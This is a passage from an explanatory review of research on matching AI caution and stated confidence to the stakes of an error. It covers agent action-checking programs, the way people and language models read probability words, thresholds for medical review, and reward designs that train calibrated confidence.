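- Ship without checking: 0.1 × L.
- Check, and ship only if the check confirms the address: $1 + 0.14 × $10 + 0.005 × L.
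- Decline: $10.

The 0.14 is the chance that the check rejects the address, and the 0.005 is the chance that it confirms a wrong one. The agent should ship without checking if L is below about $25, check if L is between $25 and $1,520, and decline if L is higher, because even a successful check would then leave too much risk to justify its cost.

The researchers built this calculation into AMV-Guard, a program that reviews an agent's actions before they take effect. They tested it in a simulation where they had deliberately made some of the agent's memories out of date. Harm occurred in 69% of cases when the agent always went ahead, 28% when it checked everything first, and 7% with AMV-Guard. Checking everything still left so much harm partly because some of the checks were unreliable. AMV-Guard also spent about a third less on checks than a version that didn't adapt its plan to the results.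 However, it allowed only 44% of the proposed actions to go ahead.

### Weighing probability by consequence

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose a similar program for agents' actions in general. For each action, CASEL estimates the probability of failure and the harm that failure would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then chooses the precaution with the lowest total cost:

share of failures that remain × probability × harm + cost of the precaution.

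CASEL can handle three actions differently even when each has a 20% chance of failing. With the paper's standard costs, it would immediately run a search with a potential harm of 0.05, because the expected harm of 0.01 is less than the 0.02 cost of an automatic check. It would first try a reversible edit with a potential harm of 0.5 in a sandbox, a copy of the system where mistakes do no damage. It would send an irreversible transfer with a potential harm of 0.9 to a person for approval. A program that considered only the probability of failure would treat all three alike.

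Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL in a simulation with 6,000 runs of 20 actions each, repeated 20 times. They counted a run as harmful if it included a failure with a harm of at least 0.45. Every method in the table except the first used the same amount of computing.

| How the program decides | Harmful runs | Average harm per run | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 32.76% | 0.428 | 0% |
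| By probability of failure | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| By harm | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| By probability × harm | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |
| CASEL, with automatic checks only | 15.53% | 0.194 | 0% |

CASEL halved the share of harmful runs compared with a program that considered only the probability of failure. Multiplying probability by harm worked about as well but sent 45% more actions to a person. Considering only harm led to the fewest harmful runs, because small failures don't count as harmful runs, but average harm was higher. The last row shows that much of CASEL's benefit comes from choosing precautions based on whether an action can be undone.

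All these results depend on assumptions about how well the precautions work. In the simulation, an automatic check prevents 58% of failures, a sandbox 85% and human approval 96%. The researchers chose these figures without measuring them. When they halved the effectiveness of every precaution, 21% of runs were harmful under CASEL, compared with 24% for the program that used only the probability of failure.

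The simulation used no language model, and CASEL normally received calibrated probabilities. When the researchers halved its estimates of failure, the share of harmful runs rose to 16.6%. Real agents can underestimate failure by much more. Gemini 3 Pro's reviews of its finished code implied a 23% chance of failure on average, but 78% of the attempts failed. A program like CASEL would therefore need to correct an agent's confidence before using it.

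### Spending more effort where failure is worse

An agent can also take care by thinking longer or trying a task several times. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models do this for software tasks where failure would be serious. A language model sorted 300 tasks from the SWE-bench Lite test into three levels by the harm a failure could cause. The lowest level covered problems such as formatting errors, and the highest covered hidden data corruption, security failures and irreversible deletion. A task's harm level had almost no correlation with its difficulty.

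Models' own reasoning effort increased only weakly with the harm an error could cause, or not at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned 20.5% longer on the most serious tasks than on the least serious ones, and o4-mini 31.4% longer, but the rank correlations between harm and reasoning length were only 0.20 and 0.24. Qwen3-8B showed no relationship. Two other models often reached their reasoning limit, so the length of their reasoning could vary little between tasks.

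He and colleagues therefore had a small language model use the problem report to predict the harm before any system tried to solve the problem. They assigned the quarter of tasks with the highest predicted harm to a group of strong AI systems and the rest to weaker ones. The table compares this with other ways of choosing the same number of tasks.

| How tasks were chosen for the strong systems | Success on the most serious tasks | Success on all tasks |
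|---|---|---|
| At random | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| By predicted difficulty | 29.0% | 18.1% |
| By predicted harm | 51.1% | 18.4% |

Overall success hardly changed because assigning tasks by predicted harm only moved effort from one task to another. The strong systems solved 59% of the most serious tasks and the weak ones solved 7%. Sending a random quarter of those tasks to the strong systems and the rest to the weak ones should solve about 20%. Assigning them by predicted harm sent most of them to the strong systems. This result is based on only 44 tasks in the most serious group.

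The researchers also tested the idea with Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, giving the chosen tasks eight attempts and the others one. Harm-weighted losses from failure were 18.6% lower than when they chose tasks by difficulty, and about 10% lower than when they chose at random. They counted a task as solved if any attempt passed the tests, so in practice a user would also need a way to identify the successful attempt.

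Extra effort is most useful where failure is serious and the effort is likely to prevent it, so the ideal ranking multiplies the harm by the expected improvement. He and colleagues could not predict that improvement reliably, so their method uses harm alone. The method helps little when extra effort rarely improves the result, as on a set of financial questions they tried. On a set of mathematics problems, choosing by difficulty worked better than choosing by harm unless the researchers assumed that the most serious errors were at least about 30 times as harmful as the least serious ones.

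## Does the confidence in AI advice reflect the harm an error would do?

When an AI model only gives advice, the user decides how much care to take, often based on nothing more than a phrase such as "this is unlikely". People interpret such phrases differently depending on how bad the outcome would be, and psychologists were studying this long before chatbots existed.

### "Possible" deafness and "possible" insomnia

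Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that how people interpret a probability word depends on how severe and how common they think the event is. People tend to read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is worse, which is called the severity effect.

In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) studied the effect with two conditions that were about equally common in France. They asked 810 adults to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and then the same for deafness. Participants rated how well each percentage from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. The best-matching percentage averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness.

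Bonnefon and Villejoubert think the explanation is politeness. Only 17% of participants thought the doctor said "possibly" about insomnia to break the news gently, but 60% thought so about deafness. Participants who assumed tact gave average probabilities of 71% for insomnia and 74% for deafness, while those who thought the doctor was unsure gave 57% and 55%. If only 17% had assumed tact about deafness, the average estimate for deafness would have been about 58%, and the severity effect would have disappeared. However, participants explained the doctor's wording after giving their percentages, so some may have settled on a high probability and then concluded that the doctor was being kind.

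Weber and Hilton suggested that severe outcomes draw people's attention to higher probabilities. A third explanation is that people lean towards the less harmful mistake, which for a disaster usually means overestimating its chance. An experiment in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) fits this explanation better than politeness, because no one was breaking bad news to a patient. Readers told that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" gave the phrase a higher number when the rise would submerge an island than when high cliffs protected it.

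### Speakers change their words too

Listeners have some reason to suspect that speakers choose probability phrases out of tact when giving bad news. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, asked 132 Americans to tell a friend about a 50% chance that the friend's shares would lose value, in one scenario, or that the friend's newly bought used car would break down, in the other. Participants picked one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and then gave their reason.

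| Reason for the choice of words | Understated the chance, shares | Understated the chance, car |
|---|---|---|
| To convey the probability | 6% | 14% |
| To be tactful | 26% | 51% |
| To be cautious in case of being wrong | 47% | 42% |

The groups that wanted to be tactful or cautious had only 17 to 35 people each, but they differed from those who just wanted to inform by enough that it could easily affect a decision. For example, a friend who would sell the shares if the chance of a loss were above 40% would sell on hearing "50%", but might keep them on hearing "a small probability". In the car scenario, though, people who worried about being wrong overstated the chance as often as they understated it.

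Weather forecasters tend to overstate the chance of severe events. Liefgreen and colleagues gave forecasters and other weather professionals in Southeast Asia the numerical probability of some damage and asked them to issue a warning on a grid, with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Although participants could express severity separately, they tended to choose a higher likelihood category for severe damage than for minor damage with the same probability. The effect appeared in the Philippines but not Indonesia in a pilot study, and in Indonesia and Vietnam but not Malaysia or the Philippines in the main study.

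When participants in the main study later translated warnings back into probabilities, they generally gave higher ones for severe damage. Severity can therefore inflate a probability twice, once when the forecaster picks a warning category and again when someone interprets it.

Liefgreen and colleagues think a perfectly calibrated forecaster should keep likelihood and severity separate, because users have different thresholds for acting. But they defend some exaggeration when forecasters are unsure of the probability, since missing a disaster is worse than raising a false alarm. This defence is strongest when forecasters have to choose a single option. If they can write a sentence instead, and think the chance is equally likely to be 20% or 40%, they can say so and let users decide how careful to be.

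### How models use probability words

Language models learned these words from people and mostly use them in a similar way. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign probabilities to 11 words and phrases. On average, the models ranked them in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% in earlier studies of people. The words were presented without context, so the study did not test whether severity affects the probabilities.

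Petridis and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model assigns a higher probability to a phrase such as "likely" when it is attached to a statement the model rates as true. People do this too, but much less.

A user also needs to know whether a model's "likely" is a good sign that its answer is right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numbers people attach to 115 phrases and used them to convert the hedges in two models' answers into probabilities. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, and worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics.

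In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested whether the stakes affect the words models choose to describe risk. They gave nine models a list of risk estimates from a fictional forecasting program and asked them to summarise the risk with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Some scenarios were serious, such as floods, cancer and severe allergic reactions, and others were minor, such as restaurants and sightings of the northern lights. The stakes had no consistent effect on how well the phrases matched the estimates, although six scenarios are too few for a firm conclusion. GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase when given the same estimates again, and its phrases were on average within 8 percentage points of expert definitions. Most of the other models, many of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points.

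The models did worse when they had to describe how uncertain the estimates were. All of them relied on a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", whether or not the estimates agreed closely. This is partly understandable because the estimates never varied much. For risks near 50%, their standard deviation ranged from about 1.6 to 7 percentage points. The test therefore doesn't show how the models would describe a risk that could be anywhere from 5% to 80%.

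### Fewer numbers for serious conditions

Models in that experiment had to choose a phrase, but when they can answer freely, they may avoid being specific. In March 2025, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025, *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*) sent each of four chatbots 800 simulated patient questions about the meaning of ten terms, such as "rare" and "likely". They varied the severity of the condition and whether the patient sounded anxious.

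ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave no number in about 93% of their answers, Grok 2.0 in 76% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%. The odds of getting no number were 3.25 times as high when the condition was severe and 4.63 times as high when the patient sounded anxious. A model that would otherwise leave out the number half the time would leave it out 76% of the time when the condition was severe and 82% of the time when the patient sounded anxious.

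People seem to do the opposite. According to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), speakers in medicine tend to prefer numbers to words, especially when the consequences are serious. The chatbots did adapt to anxious patients in other ways, giving them answers that were 69% longer and slightly easier to read. This may have helped some patients, but a longer answer without a number still doesn't tell them how large the risk is.

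Jackson and colleagues then required the models to give a number in every answer. The table compares the models' average answers for mild conditions and calm patients with results from earlier studies of people and with the European Commission's guidelines for describing side effects.

| Term | European guidelines | People | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 4.2% |
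| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 58.7% | 36.2% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% |

The models' figures would badly mislead someone reading a European medicine leaflet. Suppose a patient would accept a drug if the chance of liver damage were below 1%. The leaflet lists the damage as "rare", which means at most 0.1%, so the patient should accept the drug. But if a chatbot explains that "rare" means about 4%, the patient will refuse it.

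Severity or anxiety also made a statistically significant difference to the numbers in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and term. The published results don't give the direction or size of these changes, so they don't show whether models have the severity effect found in people. Some of the changes may be tiny, because Gemini 2.0 gave the same number every time for several terms, and even a small shift is statistically significant when answers are that consistent.

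### Two ways to hedge badly

An adviser can hedge in the same way on trivial and serious matters. Suppose the lawyer from the earlier examples reads "I'm 90% sure, but please verify this" in a model's answers about both the month of a decision and the existence of a ruling. The 90% is right in both cases, but the model shouldn't recommend the same check for both, because only the ruling is worth checking. A lawyer who sees the warning on every answer may learn to ignore it, and then rely on a ruling without checking that it exists.

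An adviser can also become vague on serious matters even when the probability is clear. Sirota and Juanchich's participants did this when they described a chance they knew was 50% as small. Such a description misstates the probability, and the user can't correct it without knowing the adviser's motive. A user who assumes the adviser was being tactful will adjust the estimate upwards, which is an error if the adviser was unsure instead.

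The chatbots' reluctance to give numbers for severe conditions resembles the second fault. Some of the terms have official numerical definitions, and the severity of an illness is no reason to withhold them. But the experiment can't show why the models did this. They may have learned it from cautious medical writing or from training that discourages specific medical claims. Leaving out a number may also be reasonable when a word has no agreed meaning. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues likewise say they can't tell poor calibration from appropriate restraint when models avoid extreme words.

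The evidence for the first fault is indirect. Ulmer and colleagues examined answers from five commercial models and found that the use of hedges depended heavily on the subject and the conversation. The match between hedging and accuracy ranged from excellent to reversed, with more hedging on correct answers than on wrong ones. If a model hedges on every medical question because the subject is medicine, its hedges don't help a patient tell which answers need checking.

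### Which medical answers can go unchecked?

A hospital that uses a model to answer questions about scans needs a rule for which answers a doctor must review. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, measured how many answers could skip review if at most 20% of those accepted may be wrong. They tested five models with publicly available weights and nine ways of measuring confidence. The procedure has three steps:

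1. Collect the model's answers and confidence for questions with known answers.
2. For each of 100 possible confidence thresholds, calculate a cautious upper limit on the error rate among the answers above it.
3. Use the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit at or below 20%.

With a single threshold for all five models, the best measure of confidence allowed only 11.5% of answers about X-rays and other scans to skip review. For pathology images, no threshold met the 20% limit. Taken individually, the three most accurate models could each skip review for about half of their answers about scans. Training a confidence measure on 500 of the hospital's own questions and setting the threshold with another 500 raised the share of scan answers that could skip review, across all five models, from 6.8% to 37.6%. No method met a 5% limit for the five models together.

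Good calibration did not guarantee a useful threshold. On the scans, 7.6% of answers could skip review using the measure with the lowest expected calibration error (3%), compared with 11.5% using simple scores based on token probabilities. The threshold depends on how reliable the most confident answers are, while calibration error is an average over all answers.

Confidence was also no lower for a serious kind of mistake. On one set of questions, the researchers replaced the medical images with unrelated photographs, and some answers stayed the same. Those answers evidently did not depend on the patient's scan, but none of the confidence measures the researchers had trained scored them lower.

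An error limit of this kind, like a calibration chart, gives a misnamed organ and a missed tumour the same weight. If two of 20 errors each do 100 times as much harm as any of the others, removing ten of the minor errors would halve the error rate but reduce the total harm by less than 5%.

A hospital could set a stricter limit for questions where an error would be serious, but it would need far more data to check that the limit holds. To show that at most 0.1% of accepted answers are wrong, with the same allowance for trying 100 thresholds, it would need about 7,600 accepted answers without an error. The researchers had 1,047 questions about scans for setting thresholds.

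### What should an adviser say?

A patient can weigh a risk only if the adviser gives the probability and the harm separately. Suppose someone's symptoms carry a 1% chance of a dangerous infection. Seeing a doctor today costs $200 and prevents the harm, while waiting costs $100,000 on average if the infection is present. Waiting has an expected cost of $1,000, so the patient should go. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected cost would be $100 and waiting would be reasonable. "Very unlikely" describes both probabilities. When the possible harm is great, the decision often depends on differences between small probabilities that ordinary words don't express.

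An adviser needs to be as careful about the size of a harm as about its probability. Suppose an untreated infection usually costs $10,000 but costs $910,000 in one case out of ten. The average is $100,000, but a patient told only about the usual case would multiply $10,000 by 1%, get $100, and stay at home. The adviser should therefore describe the typical outcome, the worst plausible one, and how often the worst one happens.

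The adviser should also say what would change the advice. Here, the patient should see a doctor if the chance of infection is above 0.2%. If having no fever would lower the chance from 1% to 0.1%, the adviser can help most by asking the patient to take their temperature. If nothing the patient can check at home would bring the chance below 0.2%, further questions would only delay the visit.

Answers usually contain several claims, and a single confidence figure doesn't show which of them is doubtful. If an answer about a medicine gives its brand name, whether to take it with food, and the maximum dose, 70% confidence in the whole answer could reflect doubt about the brand name or about the dose. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) splits answers into short claims and gives each one a confidence score,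 so a user can check the doubtful claims first.

Separate scores are still limited by the model's knowledge. On questions designed around common misconceptions, the method gave GPT-4o an expected calibration error of 0.41, compared with 0.12 for a simple statistical correction to the confidence in the whole answer. The model gave the false claims high scores, so the method didn't flag them. A patient who asks about a maximum dose should therefore check the answer against the leaflet even when the model is confident, because checking takes a minute and an overdose could be fatal.

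## How can a model be trained to get both probability and size right?

The usual way of training models does little to make their confidence show which of their claims are doubtful. In reinforcement learning, the model tries each question several times, a program scores every attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers commonly give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since "I don't know" also earns 0, a model that maximises points will always guess, and the reward doesn't discourage it from sounding sure.

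*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the right answers. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, Qwen3-8B reached 84% accuracy with the reward and 81% with fine-tuning, but the expected calibration error of its token probabilities was 0.15 with the reward and 0.06 with fine-tuning. The rewarded model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which makes its final token nearly certain even if the reasoning was bad. Yaldiz and colleagues reduced the calibration error by up to nine percentage points by making the token's probability part of the training objective.

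### A reward for honest confidence

Suppose the model also states a confidence p in its answer, and receives

2p − p² if the answer is right, and −p² if it is wrong.

This is the usual point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty, since 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The last term is zero only when p = q, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Its expected score is then q², which rises with q, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for one with a 50% chance.

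The reward needs the point for accuracy because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, doing this earns 0, which is less than an honest attempt with some chance of success earns on average.

Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score would again reward a model for giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. That answer would still earn 0, while an honest answer at 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that the Brier version rewards both honesty and accuracy, and that other proper scores can do the same if their penalties have an upper limit.

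They trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the cases they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | ECE, same kind | Accuracy, six other tests | ECE, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
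| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other tests it halved the error, but the remaining gap of 21 points is large. When the model gave different answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

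Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on whether its answers were right to reason about its uncertainty, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on confidence had an error of 0.09 even without this reasoning.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with the same reward on factual questions. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers that the model gave with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%.

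*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after. The reward compares the first figure with the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed, and the second with whether this particular answer is right. The first figure helps a user decide whether to give the model the task, and the second whether to rely on the result. On a set of mathematics problems, the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model was 52.5% lower than with the best single-figure method, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best.

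### Adding the stakes

None of these rewards includes the cost of an error, so a wrong month and an invented ruling still count the same. Developers could multiply the reward for each question by its stakes, s. The expected reward becomes

s × [q² − (p − q)²],

and the best report is still p = q. What changes is how much each question matters. Suppose extra work would raise the chance of a right answer from 50% to 60%, which raises q² by 0.11. The work is worth 0.11 on a question with stakes of 1 and 11 on a question with stakes of 100. Misstating the probability by ten points costs 0.01 on the first question and 1 on the second. A model that can't be accurate and calibrated everywhere therefore has most to gain from being so where errors are expensive.

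This works as intended only if the model can tell which questions are expensive. Recall the 1,000 answers of which 900 were cheap and 94.4% accurate, and 100 were costly and 50% accurate. If the model can't distinguish them and has to give one confidence for all, the unweighted reward is highest at 90%. With errors weighted at 1 and 100, the reward is highest at

(850 × 1 + 50 × 100) / (900 × 1 + 100 × 100) = 53.7%.

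That figure predicts the total loss correctly, since 46.3% of 10,900 is about 5,050. But it is far off as a probability, because 90% of the answers are right. A model can get both the probabilities and the loss right only if it can identify the questions where a wrong answer causes a large loss.

Developers also have to set the weight before they know the outcome. If they multiplied the penalty by 10 only for wrong answers, a model that is 90% sure would get the lowest expected penalty by outputting 47%. Similarly, if forecasts count for more when a flood happens, forecasters score best by exaggerating the risk of a flood.

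A more practical obstacle is that the most common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), can remove the extra weight a developer gives to high-stakes questions. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a developer multiplies every reward in the group by 100, the standard deviation also grows by a factor of 100, and the two cancel out. The weight can affect training only if the developer leaves out the division.

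### Training with a stated penalty

Developers can score a model's decision to answer or abstain instead of asking it for a probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests tell the model how confident it must be to answer. For a confidence target t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%. (The paper lists 2 as the penalty for 75%, but the formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to 67%.) If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model can lose points just for being more or less cautious than the scoring rewards. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error would cause in practice, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

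Training with one fixed penalty builds one threshold into the model. In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model this way to write a marker whenever it became unsure during its reasoning. The marker lowered the model's score by 1.5 points if the final answer was right and raised it by 2 points if the answer was wrong, so the model should have used it whenever its chance of being right was below 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. But a user who needs 99% certainty can't rely on an unmarked answer, because the model is trained to leave out the marker once its chance of being right is above 57%.

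One model could serve all users if it learned to follow whatever target the prompt gives. In 2025, researchers trained a model on randomly chosen targets, but its error rate hardly changed with the target. They blamed the noise from training on so many targets at once, while other researchers suspected that a single model lacks the capacity to follow them all. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

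Suppose the model tries a question eight times, gives four wrong answers and abstains four times. With a target of 50%, the rewards are −1 and 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO converts the rewards to −1 and +1. With a target of 90%, the rewards are −9 and 0, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so GRPO again converts them to −1 and +1, even though the penalty is nine times as large. The size of the penalty can affect the converted rewards only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare and became rarer during training.

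He and colleagues left out the division, which made training unstable. A wrong answer loses 9 points at a target of 90% and only 0.11 at a target of 10%, so the high targets dominated training. Multiplying all the rewards for a target t by 1 − t makes the penalty t and the reward for a right answer 1 − t. The threshold stays the same and no penalty exceeds 1, but the model then failed to learn the difference between targets. The researchers therefore started with the original rewards and phased in the multiplication.

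When the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way declined more questions, from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the 90% target. These figures are averages over eight tests. The model did worst on obscure facts, where its accuracy was on average 38 points below the target. Models trained by the earlier methods barely changed as the target rose.

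Rewarding honest confidence also rewards good decisions because the reward, like the Brier score, averages over users with different thresholds. Suppose a program accepts an answer whenever the model's stated confidence is at least a target t, and each accepted answer scores 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong. The total score over all targets is half of the confidence reward, as He and colleagues show. Training a model to state honest confidence therefore trains it for every target at once, as long as something other than the model compares its confidence with the target.

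He and colleagues tested both approaches with this score, averaged over targets and the eight tests. The confidence reward did better with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 against 0.153), and direct training did better with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.188 against 0.146). The model trained with the confidence reward stated its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, so a program using its figures would accept the same answers at a target of 91% as at 99%, the range that high-stakes decisions depend on.

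### Rewarding a whole distribution

*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict quantities by sampling several predictions, scoring the whole set with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and giving each prediction credit for what it adds. The more obvious reward, minus the squared error of each prediction, encourages every prediction to move to the mean, so the model ends up giving nearly the same number each time, however uncertain it is.

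The reward for the set, R, is the negative of the sample CRPS. It equals half the average distance between two predictions minus the predictions' average distance from the true value. The credit for one prediction is R for the full set minus R for the set without that prediction.

Suppose the predictions are 3, 4 and 8 and the true value is 5. Their average distance from 5 is 2. The average distance between two predictions, counting each one paired with itself, is 20/9, and half of that is about 1.11, so R = −2 + 1.11 = −0.89.

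| Prediction removed | Reward for the other two | Credit for the prediction | Minus squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.00 | 0.11 | −4 |
| 4 | −1.25 | 0.36 | −1 |
| 8 | −1.25 | 0.36 | −9 |

The 8 is the furthest from the truth but gets as much credit as the 4, because it is the only prediction above the truth. Training compares each credit with the group's average, 0.28, so it would make 4 and 8 more likely and 3 less likely. Training on squared error would make 8 less likely. Spread alone is not rewarded, however. If the third prediction were 12 instead of 8, its credit would be −0.08.

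The sample formula slightly underestimates spread because it includes each prediction's distance from itself, which is always zero. With the 12 predictions per question that Park and colleagues used, the spread term averages 11/12 of its correct value, which pushes the model towards distributions that are a little too narrow.

They trained Qwen3-4B to predict the running time of graphics-processor programs, the memory use of Python programs, and three properties of molecules. The rank correlation between predicted and actual running times was 0.66, compared with 0.61 after fine-tuning and 0.60 with the squared-error reward. Errors on the molecular properties were also smaller than with the other two methods, but specialised chemistry models did better.

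The effect on uncertainty was larger. For memory use, the standard deviation of the model's predictions was 303 with the new reward and 0.002 with squared error, in the same units. Across the five datasets, the coverage of 90% intervals was off by an average of 3 percentage points with the new reward, 15 after fine-tuning and 42 with squared error. These figures include a statistical correction that Park and colleagues applied to the spread for all three methods, so they don't measure how well the raw predictions would cover the true values.

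Large misses remained a weakness of the new reward. It gave the best CRPS on four datasets, but on running times it scored 0.339, worse than fine-tuning's 0.307. Its distributions were narrower, and it did much worse on a few difficult cases. Without the worst 2% of cases, it scored slightly better than fine-tuning. Park and colleagues treat this as a peculiarity of one dataset, but someone who bears the consequences of the largest errors can't leave those cases out.

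Their training also used GRPO with the division by the standard deviation. They consider this an advantage because the reward needs no adjustment for quantities in different units. The division also means that questions where the predictions miss by thousands have no more influence on training than questions where they miss by a fraction.

### Learning from digits

A language model already has a distribution over numbers, because it assigns a probability to each next digit. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* uses this to train the distribution directly, without sampling predictions. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) have the model write every number at the same length, so that 42 becomes 042, and multiply the digit probabilities to get the probability of each number.

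The chance of exceeding a threshold then takes very little calculation. A three-digit number is above 684 if its first digit is above 6, or if it starts with 6 and the second digit is 9, or if it starts with 68 and the third digit is above 4. Suppose the model gives a 5% chance to a first digit above 6 and a 10% chance to a 6. After a 6, it gives 10% each to an 8 and a 9, and after 68, it gives 50% to a digit above 4. The chance of exceeding 684 is

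0.05 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 6.5%.

The model can compute all the digit probabilities it needs in a single pass, even if thousands of numbers lie above the threshold.

This lets a model learn from incomplete observations. If a tester stops a program after ten seconds, its full running time is unknown but would be more than ten seconds. Throwing such cases away removes many of the largest values from the training data. Yan and colleagues instead train the model to give a high probability to the running time being above the limit.

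They tested this on the running-time data that Park and colleagues used, adding artificial time limits that cut off 45% of the training examples but keeping all the true running times for the test. The CRPS was 6.8% lower than when they trained only on the complete examples, and the Brier score for whether a program would exceed a fixed time limit improved from 0.155 to 0.128. Replacing each incomplete observation with a single representative number gave worse results than discarding it.

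With complete observations, developers can choose between the log score and the CRPS. Yan and colleagues trained on the CRPS by checking two thresholds per example, chosen at random from 9,999. On artificial data, training on the log score gave a slightly better CRPS (0.2165) than training on the CRPS itself (0.2197). Training on the log score uses every digit of the true number, while their CRPS training uses only the thresholds it checks.

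The developer's choice of digits and scale also sets a largest possible value. If the scale stops at 9,999, the model assigns no probability to anything higher, even though a fat-tailed loss could exceed that.

### Training for extremes

Developers can improve forecasts of rare, large values by giving the top of the scale more weight during training. Most of the evidence comes from weather forecasting, where statistical models turn a set of simulations into a probability distribution.

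Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, first tried weighting each training example by the wind speed that occurred. They used forecasts two days ahead for 124 British weather stations. On the windiest tenth of cases, the model's CRPS was 26% better than after ordinary training. But the weighting rewarded exaggeration, so the model predicted strong winds far too often, and its Brier score for whether they would occur was 18% worse.

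They then trained on the threshold-weighted CRPS, under which forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. This improved forecasts of extreme winds at various thresholds but made forecasts of ordinary winds worse.

In theory, no such trade-off is necessary. A model that can represent the true distribution, and has enough data, will find it under any strictly proper score. The trouble is that real models are too simple. Suppose 95% of building projects have a standard deviation of 10 days and the rest 40 days, all with an average of 100, and no one can tell them apart in advance. The true chance of taking more than 130 days is 1.3%. A forecaster who has to use a normal distribution centred on 100 can choose only its width:

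| Stated standard deviation | Forecast chance of more than 130 days | Outcomes inside the 50% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.13% | 48% |
| 13.4 days | 1.3% | 61% |

The first forecast is nearly accurate in the middle of the distribution but too low by a factor of nine in the tail. The second is accurate at 130 days but too wide in the middle. Wessel and colleagues reduced this trade-off by combining the two kinds of training and by averaging forecasts from differently trained models.

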